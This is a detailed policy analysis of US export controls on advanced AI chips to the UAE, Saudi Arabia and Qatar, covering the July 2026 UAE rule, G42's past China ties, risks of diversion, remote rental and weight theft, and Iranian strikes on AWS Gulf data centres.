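On 15 May 2025 the United States and the UAE concluded a framework on advanced technology cooperation. They agreed to work together on AI and semiconductors and to launch the Abu Dhabi campus, and the UAE promised matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The framework did not change export rules or license any chips, so G42 still needed a licence for each shipment.

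Those licences came slowly. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a Just Security analysis, traces the delay to several parts of the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld the licences until it had pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at worries about sending sensitive technology there, possibly because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relations with China.

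In November 2025 Commerce authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and HUMAIN. That was about a third of the 100,000 chips that G42 had sought for each year in earlier talks, and about 6% of the 600,000 that HUMAIN had announced with Nvidia for Saudi and American sites. Still, 35,000 GB300s have the computing power of about 87,000 H100s, well over the default ceiling that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have set for an entire country.

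Commerce made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that some UAE companies had to set up special compliance programmes for such authorisations, covering physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. Chips did not always arrive quickly after approval. Just Security found that HUMAIN had received at least some of its chips in December 2025, while G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026.

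### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS did not ask for public comment first, because the 2018 act exempts export rules from that step. The UAE is the first Arab country in A:5 (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*, in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News).

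Much of the change concerns goods other than chips. Since July, for instance, exporters have been able to use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone controlled for missile technology reasons at an Emirati arms fair. BIS has also dropped certain restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes. Missile, chemical and biological items that needed a licence because of their own classification still need one, but they can now qualify for more exceptions.

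Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would by itself have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, since BIS doesn't enforce it for countries in that group. BIS therefore restored the requirement for the UAE alone. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a new list of approved entities, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the rules. BIS limited Licence Exception STA in the same way, although exporters can normally use it for any eligible buyer in an A:5 country.

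| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA for other goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to favour its licence applications | No | Not applicable |
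| Any other buyer | No, but it may ask to join the list | No | Not applicable |

The rule sets no maximum number of chips for any listed buyer. For G42, this is the biggest change from November 2025, when it had a limit of 35,000.

G42's and Core42's approval is temporary. BIS explained that they will have to apply to keep it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS never defined the phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, moving their headquarters there or selling most of their shares to Americans, and these would have very different effects on who controls the companies. Emirati officials have reportedly promised majority American ownership, according to Just Security, and G42 was considering share sales to US investors in July.

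The condition about becoming American appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. The list itself ends the approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even a fully American G42 would therefore need BIS to act before that date to keep its approval.

The promise to MGX also appears only in the explanation. As Morgan Lewis stresses, it authorises nothing by itself, so MGX's suppliers must still apply for each transaction, though they have a better chance of approval than most applicants.

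A place on the list can replace years of separate licences. To apply, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. BIS judges each case on American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant complies with the rules and its past record. The Defense and Energy departments, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

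BIS expects the rule to remove about 50 licence applications a year, but that number is a poor measure of the rule's importance because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Four buyers under the rule

Suppose that four buyers each want 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

**Microsoft's UAE subsidiary** needs no licence. The UAE still has a licence requirement for these chips, which are in the top category, but Microsoft is on the list and its approval extends to subsidiaries. The supplier must still confirm that the subsidiary is the ultimate consignee and the only end user, or that any others are on the list too. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), another law firm's guide, advises exporters to continue sanctions, end-use and restricted-party checks. Khazna, the data-centre operator and landlord, is not named on the list,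 and the text does not extend G42's approval to its subsidiaries in general. That probably doesn't matter if Khazna only supplies the building and the power, but it might if Khazna takes delivery of the chips or runs them.

After April 2027, G42 can keep buying chips as before if BIS has extended its approval, whether because G42 has become American or for some other reason, or if G42 has applied and the commerce secretary has agreed. Otherwise, the supplier needs a licence for all 10,000 chips, and BIS can again attach conditions. The end of the approval would not by itself force G42 to give back chips it already has, because the rule governs new shipments and transfers. G42 therefore has a strong reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April, and the 200 MW of new buildings in Abu Dhabi give it and its partners somewhere to put them.

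An unlisted Emirati state company, such as Abu Dhabi's national oil company, needs a licence. The approval for government agencies explicitly excludes state-owned corporations, as well as the agencies' contractors and grantees. The list doesn't settle whether the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, one of seven emirates, counts as a UAE government agency. MBZUAI is state-backed but is a university, so it may not qualify.

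But the oil company may not need to own any chips. BIS has held since 2009 that selling computing over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed that position for customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries, so an Emirati company can still rent from Core42 or Microsoft. In practice, the list determines who may own and operate the chips in the UAE more than who may use them.

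HUMAIN needs a licence and cannot join the list in Supplement No. 8, which applies only in the UAE. The November 2025 authorisation lets it receive up to 35,000 chips. Its current projects with xAI and Nvidia appear to need about 45,000, so its suppliers will have to apply again.

American companies face the same difference between the two countries. xAI can bring GB300s into Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one for the same chips in Saudi Arabia.

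### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have long been in Group D:4, and neither is in A:5. BIS announced no change for either country when it upgraded the UAE in July. The November rule restored the licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 to the regulations, after eighteen months in which exporters had to rely on BIS's statements about what it would enforce.

That rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thought chips were likely to be diverted from there to China. BIS exempted American companies only in those five countries, as long as exporters report the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Saudi Arabia, even though BIS considers Malaysia a diversion risk.

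Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar appears to have publicly requested the UAE's status, though Just Security predicted in July that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states would "no doubt seek a similar arrangement". Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers other Gulf countries. A Saudi version would presumably name HUMAIN, G42's counterpart, and raise the same question of what makes a company American. That would be harder to answer for HUMAIN because PIF and Aramco own all of it. In the meantime, BIS can license HUMAIN case by case, which keeps Washington's conditions in place.

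### Is the UAE's access unrestricted?

Most Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence to receive advanced AI chips, just as they did before the July rule. Morgan Lewis says the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE. Just Security wrote that the rule gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, but its statement that Commerce had "lifted restrictions" on exporting AI chips to the UAE is wrong for the country as a whole.

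The statement about G42 is closer to the truth. Until April 2027 the company can buy as many chips as it can pay for and Nvidia will supply, without the conditions that came with its licences. It still has to pass the end-use and end-user checks in Part 744, which apply even to companies on the list, and it can't receive military goods under STA. Reuters reported more precisely that the UAE government and approved companies would have licence-free access (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

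Just Security also calls G42 "state-run", which does not fit the rule well. BIS listed G42 as a commercial company, separately from the government and with an expiry date. BIS's approval of the government excludes state-owned corporations, so it would not have covered G42 if BIS had regarded the company as one.

### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies easing export controls for the UAE mainly on defence grounds. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India had at the time, and the two countries have worked against Iran and its allies for decades. The BIS announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran that began in February. BIS argues that the UAE can be trusted with sensitive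 goods because it has built its own system of trade controls and because an American export control officer works there.

This is a good argument for the half of the rule that covers drones, satellites and military equipment, but a weaker one for the half that covers chips. The defence designation came before the November 2025 approvals, and Washington still thought at that point that G42 needed a limit and conditions. The military help also came from the UAE government, not G42. BIS seems to have recognized the difference, since it gave the armed forces full STA and G42 none.

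Part of the commercial argument, as Freifeld noted, is the revenue that American technology companies stand to gain. Eight of the largest can now equip their Emirati data centres without waiting for licences. The UAE is also the biggest US trading partner in the Middle East and, by BIS's figure, has over $1 trillion invested in the United States. It has reaffirmed its promise to match investment in American AI infrastructure. BIS says the access will not compromise the construction of data centres in the United States, but it gives no numbers. That depends on supply, because when Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, some of those that go to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to American sites.

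The third argument is that exports give the United States influence, because Gulf governments that build on American chips and cloud services will be less likely to turn to Huawei and will have more to lose from a break with Washington. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export American AI systems as complete packages, from chips to applications. Slow licensing works against this, and Emirati leaders were growing impatient by early summer. Access to American chips also hasn't led the UAE to work exclusively with American partners. Just Security interprets MGX's increased investment in a data centre near Paris, anchored by the French developer Mistral, as an attempt to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems.

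### The case against it

Just Security mainly objects that Washington gave up leverage and got little in return. It argues that control over computing power may prove one of the most valuable US assets in the coming years, and that the UAE made no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. Licences give officials regular opportunities to ask for concessions, and they also carry conditions. Just Security warned that ending those conditions would remove the limits on Chinese customers renting Emirati chips remotely.

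BIS has since addressed part of that warning. Its November rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere supplies large amounts of computing to companies from China. Because the new control is in Part 744, G42's place on the list doesn't exempt the company.

The strongest argument that the US keeps leverage in general is the April 2027 deadline on G42's approval, which lets BIS refuse an extension or demand a change of ownership first. That leverage depends on whether Washington would use it. By then G42 may be running large data centres with American partners inside them, and cutting off its supply would hurt those partners too. The deadline doesn't apply to the UAE government, whose approval has no end date. BIS could amend the rule to remove the government from the list, as a later administration might, but that would be a more open dispute with an ally than quietly delaying a licence.

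Another objection is that the rule treats allies unequally. Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last. Saudi Arabia has the stronger complaint, because it is also an American partner that Iran has attacked, yet its chip purchases still need licences. Israel's complaint concerns STA more than chips, because Israel is in Group A:6, where BIS already waives the destination-based chip licence. Extending the UAE's terms to both countries would settle the dispute but spread access further. Refusing would lead each government to conclude that a good relationship with the White House matters more than a good compliance record.

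The Trump family's finances strengthen that suspicion. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Eric Trump, Donald Trump Jr. and Witkoff's son are behind the company. Just Security says only that these ties "may also have helped", and no public evidence shows that the purchase led to the approvals.

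The record can be read either way. The approvals after the purchase were late and much smaller than G42 wanted, which does not fit a simple exchange, and the defence partnership dates from the Biden administration. Any such rule would also have had to address G42, the UAE's largest AI company. On the other hand, the only two Emirati companies that BIS singled out, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, are both connected to the sheikh, and G42 co-founded MGX.

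A conflict of interest does damage even if it didn't affect the decision, because outsiders can't tell whether it did. BIS made this problem worse than necessary by taking no public comment, publishing no explanation of why these two companies qualified, and leaving "U.S. companies" undefined. As a result, officials serving the same president will decide in April what the sheikh's company has to do to keep its chips.

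## Preventing chips, computing time and model weights from reaching China

The US government's main worry about AI chips in the Gulf is that Chinese companies will end up using them. A dealer could ship the chips on to China, or a Chinese company could rent them remotely. Someone could also copy the weights of an American model that runs in a Gulf data centre, which would give China the model without the cost of training it. Each risk needs its own safeguard, because customs inspections can't stop remote rentals and vetting data centre customers can't stop the theft of weights.

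There is little public evidence that chips, computing time or model weights have reached China through the Gulf. Much of the suspicion comes from the past of one company, G42.

### G42's break with China

In its first years G42 worked with both Chinese and American partners. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that the United States has sanctioned, provided G42's technology infrastructure. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to drop Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Weeks later G42 announced it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, according to Fortune (2024).

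On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) accused G42 of maintaining ties with Huawei and the genetics company BGI. It also accused G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, of belonging to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that support China's military, and warned that Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI were exposing their technology to theft by doing business with G42.

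G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry. By 10 February it had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Gallagher welcomed the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Microsoft invested in G42 in April, and in June Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, praised the deal because it had pushed out Huawei. Commerce never acted on Gallagher's request and, two and a half years after his letter, put G42 on the approved-entity list.

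The most serious allegation became public in October 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use it, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the report unconfirmed.

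If the report is true, G42 passed on something more useful to China's air force than rented computing time. But the transfer happened before the break with China, so it doesn't show whether G42 has kept its word since. Still, American officials stayed cautious. The original 2025 plan allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to data centres managed by American firms. Middle East Eye cites press reports that the first licence excluded G42 and that some officials wanted to end its direct access to chips. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee still say Xiao deepened G42's ties with Beijing. No official has published evidence that G42 went back to Huawei after 2024, and G42 has not published an outside audit showing that all the Chinese equipment is gone.

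### Chinese suppliers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has kept Chinese suppliers alongside American ones. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba's cloud business sells there through a joint venture with stc, the kingdom's largest telecoms company. Prosperity7, an Aramco venture fund, reportedly joined a 2024 investment round in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025. Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN, so officials reviewing HUMAIN's next licence application have reason to ask about that investment, although it gives Zhipu no claim on HUMAIN's chips.

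HUMAIN's own partners look safer from Washington's point of view. Its chips and network equipment come from Nvidia, AMD and Cisco, and the customers it has named, xAI, AWS and Nebius, are not Chinese. (Some Gulf institutions have built models on published Chinese ones, but in that case the technology flows from China to the Gulf.)

Huawei supplied the 5G network of Vodafone Qatar, one of the country's two mobile operators. Supplying a phone network does not give Huawei access to AI chips in someone else's data centre, and Qatar has few AI chips so far.

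### Shipping chips on to China

Smugglers need a buyer who can order chips legally and then hide where they go. A front company might order servers for a data centre that doesn't exist, or a real operator might sell working servers and record them as scrap. Dubai would be a convenient place for either scheme because it is one of the world's busiest re-export ports. BIS acknowledged the problem in its July rule for the UAE, explaining that it works with Emirati authorities to keep "illicit procurement networks" from abusing the country's transport links.

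No shipment of AI chips to China has been publicly traced through the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source who listed the UAE among the countries that organised smugglers had used, but a single anonymous remark is weak evidence. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. It made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

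BIS left the Gulf states off its November list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and most Emirati buyers already needed a licence, so BIS had no reason to list them, and their absence is weak evidence that the risk there is low. BIS also gave no country-by-country evidence for the five it chose, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026).

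The profit from smuggling chips into China depends on what Chinese companies can buy legally. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, exporters can apply to sell them Nvidia's H200, the generation before Blackwell, but shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. A Chinese company that can get H200s has little reason to pay a smuggler for H100s, so smugglers would profit mainly from the Gulf's Blackwell chips. These are harder to hide, because the GB300, a Blackwell model, usually arrives in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips that weighs more than a tonne and won't run in an ordinary server room.

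In Saudi Arabia and Qatar the licence is the main safeguard, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask about the site and demand reports before anything ships. Approved buyers in the UAE need no licence, so BIS relies on the exporter's records and on visits by its own staff in the country. In the November rule, BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. The UAE, which gained its favoured status only in July, has more to lose than most countries.

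### Renting computing time

Renting computing time is much easier than smuggling chips. A Chinese company opens an account with a cloud provider, uploads its data and code, and downloads the trained model. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, because BIS didn't count renting as an export. It had reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

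BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the older licence requirement for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad was still in force. The guidance changed little in the Gulf, because exporters' doubts concerned destinations that had needed no licence before the Diffusion Rule. But BIS added that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using their existing chips until further notice. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that BIS didn't define "bona fide". A Chinese cloud company with American chips already running in Riyadh or Dubai might try to rely on this provision.

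The control on renting took effect on 19 November 2026 as section 744.24 of the export rules. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a BIS press release (2026). It requires a licence when someone ships advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to give companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, including the Gulf, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

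A company can come under the rule after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Abu Dhabi starts with only European customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides each application case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat.

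Converting the threshold into a number of chips requires each chip's TPP. BIS calculates TPP using the number format that gives the highest score and ignores speedups from skipping zeros. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's first Blackwell chips can do about 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 40,000. The GB300 is no faster on 8-bit numbers, but it does 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000.

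| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that reaches 12,000,000 TPP | Approximate power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 1 MW |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 300 | 0.7 MW |
| Blackwell (GB300) | 60,000 | 200 | 0.6 MW |

These numbers are small compared with the Gulf's plans. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could hold about 70,000 GB300s, and a Chinese tenant would cross the threshold with about 0.3% of them, or roughly 200 chips. Washington authorised 35,000 chips for HUMAIN in 2025, which is 175 times the threshold.

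A tenant can still do useful work below this threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same calculating speed. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. Leading developers now train on far larger clusters, so a tenant with 760 H100s could not keep up with them, but it could adapt an existing model, run experiments or serve a good number of users.

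### Whether the UAE rule let Chinese companies in

Just Security was right that, under the law in July 2026, the UAE rule let approved buyers rent chips to Chinese companies. BIS had warned chip sellers in 2025 that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes, but it did not restrict ordinary commercial renting. US export rules also generally release a buyer from licence conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence, so the conditions on the chips G42 had already received probably lapsed too. From 10 July to 19 November, G42 could apparently have rented any number of its chips to an ordinary Chinese company without breaking US export law. There is no public evidence that it did, and it had little to rent because it had received only a first batch of chips by July and the campus buildings were not ready.

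The November rule made the criticism out of date, because being on the approved list doesn't exempt a company from Part 744. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to G42 if it knows that G42 will rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, and G42 needs one if it takes on such customers later. The same requirements apply to Microsoft and xAI in Abu Dhabi and to HUMAIN in Riyadh.

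Just Security's wider criticism is that Washington gave up its ability to see what happens in Emirati data centres. That criticism is still partly valid, because under section 744.24 BIS mostly relies on companies to notice that they need permission and ask for it.

### Ways around the November rule

Whether a company has broken US export rules often depends on what it knew. The rules count being aware that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. An operator therefore can't protect itself by never asking who its customers are. But if it asks and a Chinese company gives it convincing forged papers, it may sell that company computing time without breaking any rule.

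Ownership is the easiest thing to falsify. BIS expects data centres to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the embargoed countries, but the licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It covers a Dubai company that is openly a subsidiary of Alibaba, but one owned equally by Huawei and an Emirati investor is a harder case, because it may not have a single ultimate parent. A company whose Chinese owner hides behind a nominee is harder still.

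BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended licence requirements for shipments of goods to foreign companies at least 50% owned by organisations on the Entity List and certain other lists (Covington, 2025). BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would not by itself cover the renting of computing time.

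A tenant might also split its orders between providers. BIS adds up the computing power at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together. Unconnected operators don't have to add up their sales, so a Chinese company could rent 190 GB300s from each of five providers. It couldn't easily train one large model across them, but it could run copies of an existing model at all five.

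The exemption for recommender systems creates a similar opening. Chips used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day, so an operator has to monitor what its customers run, as well as who they are, to detect the change.

Bureaucracy Times asks whether BIS can measure the success of its new licensing requirements, or would do better to enforce the controls it already had. The question is relevant to the Gulf. BIS has an export control presence in the UAE but gave no staff numbers in the July rule. An officer who visits a data centre can count the racks and compare them with shipping records. But to find out who is using the racks remotely, the officer needs the operator's logs and has to trust that they are complete.

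### Copying model weights

Model weights are the easiest of the three to carry. Even a very large model's weights take up no more than a few terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Chips must hold the weights in memory to run the model, so the risk begins when an American company first serves users from data centers in the Gulf, even if it does all its training in the United States.

A Chinese intelligence service could try to steal model weights by breaking in over the internet, recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment during construction. It might also approach people in the host government, which has power over the building and its staff. No public report describes anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from a Gulf data centre. This is weak evidence that the weights are secure, because Stargate UAE, the most attractive target, is not yet serving customers.

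US export rules have not controlled model weights since November, when BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on them. The control would not have stopped a thief, but it would have let BIS require good security before a developer stored them abroad. Developers now decide for themselves how well to secure the weights. They have strong commercial reasons to protect their main product, but they also want to open data centres quickly, and they would not bear all the harm to the United States if China got a copy.

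The most common measure of how well a site protects model weights is a scale of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. A site at level 1 can withstand amateurs, and one at level 2 opportunistic professionals. Level 3 is meant to defeat criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 routine operations by the strongest state hackers, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. Level 3 would therefore not be enough against a determined Chinese effort. RAND thought level 5 was years away even for American sites. G42, Khazna and HUMAIN are not known to have published a security level for their data centres.

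Just Security argues that the July rule made model weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. That is plausible for G42's own data centres. But OpenAI's weights will be on equipment that OpenAI or its American partners control, so their protection depends more on the tenant's security than on G42's licence.

### Safeguards inside the data centres

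Customer checks are the safeguard most likely to be in use in the Gulf already. An operator verifies who a customer is, who owns it, how it pays and what it wants the chips for. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says the agreement covers customer checks, physical security, cybersecurity and export controls. Some Emirati companies also had to set up compliance programmes for their 2025 licences.

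The approved-entity list sets no public security standards for G42 or any other buyer on it. By contrast, a 2024 BIS programme for trusted data centres required operators to meet demanding physical and cyber security standards before they could receive chips without individual licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Even the rules for selling H200s to China are stricter than the list on security, since the Chinese buyer must run "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

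Separate operating zones keep different users and staff apart. In the simplest version, an American company runs its own building with its own employees, and the host supplies only power and cooling. The Abu Dhabi campus partly follows this model, because G42 and the American companies are to operate separate data centres there. G42 has also described a "regulated technology environment" for its own American chips, with stricter access controls and monitoring than the rest of its network. Outsiders have not published a test of this environment.

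Location verification would help against chip smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds can be no more than 200 km away. Beijing is about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so the round trip between a server in the UAE and a chip in Beijing would take at least 60 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip cannot appear closer than it is unless the smuggler extracts the key.

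In late 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers track where their chips are, starting with Blackwell. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks compulsory. No data centre in the Gulf is publicly known to use such checks. Even a perfect location check would confirm only where a chip is, so it would not detect someone in Shenzhen remotely using a chip in Abu Dhabi.

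## Iranian attacks and the physical risk to Gulf data centres

Gulf data centres face a risk of physical attack that export controls and customer checks don't address. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Within a day Iran had also hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres.

### The strikes from March to July

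The first AWS site caught fire at about 4:30 pm UAE time on 1 March. The company blamed unspecified "objects that struck the data center", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for official permission to restore it.

Iranian drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and power loss, and water used to fight the fires ruined equipment, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran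 Strikes*.

In April a second part of the Bahrain operation failed, taking all of it offline. The same month Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the OpenAI cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus, as a potential target. The video showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people told Reuters that the map was accurate and that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked. The location had not previously been public, according to the Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

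A ceasefire followed, but it broke down in July. After projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States bombed Iran again. On 8 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait (Al-Monitor, *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes*, 2026). Four days later Iran fired on Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, and reporters in Doha saw missiles being intercepted overhead (Arab News, *Iran attacks Qatar, Bahrain and UAE after fresh US strikes over Hormuz*, 2026).

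On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Just Security reported that missiles had again hit Amazon's data centres there, but did not report that the sites were destroyed. The Bahrain operation had been offline since April, so the July strike probably interrupted little service.

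### How long customers lost service

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that customers who spread their systems over several zones can survive the loss of one. This protects well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against an enemy that attacks several sites at once.

| AWS site | Early March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
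|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 2 | Struck, on fire, without power | Data stored only there lost permanently |
| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, zone 1 | Working, with some knock-on faults | Among the affected zones, recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, whole region | One facility damaged | Offline since April, data stored only there lost permanently |

The March column comes from an AWS notice copied on Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Zone 1 was still working then, but AWS later listed it among the affected zones.

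Customers' losses depended mostly on whether they had a copy elsewhere. Kong, which makes software that manages traffic between computer programs, switched to a backup region and restored partial service about 33 hours after the first strike, according to its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). The database company MongoDB could not move its customers' Bahrain systems or restore them from backups held there. It urged customers with systems in the UAE to move them without waiting for repairs, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*.

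AWS did not confirm the permanent losses until 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike. It said most customers had by then restored their operations elsewhere. In October, the page *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* on the tracking site StatusGator still showed the UAE notice, in which AWS promised news of the repairs "in the coming months". AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

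### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI construction plans soon after the first attacks. In September six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project. Four of them expected a network of data centres spread across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

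The officials were considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect cost and schedule.

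G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This is consistent with Reuters' sources, who also expected the first phase to go ahead. G42 did not say where it would build the other 4 GW.

Spreading computing capacity across several sites means that one strike destroys less, but every site needs its own grid connection, staff and air defences. Operators can divide inference among many buildings with little difficulty, but training one very large model is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links.

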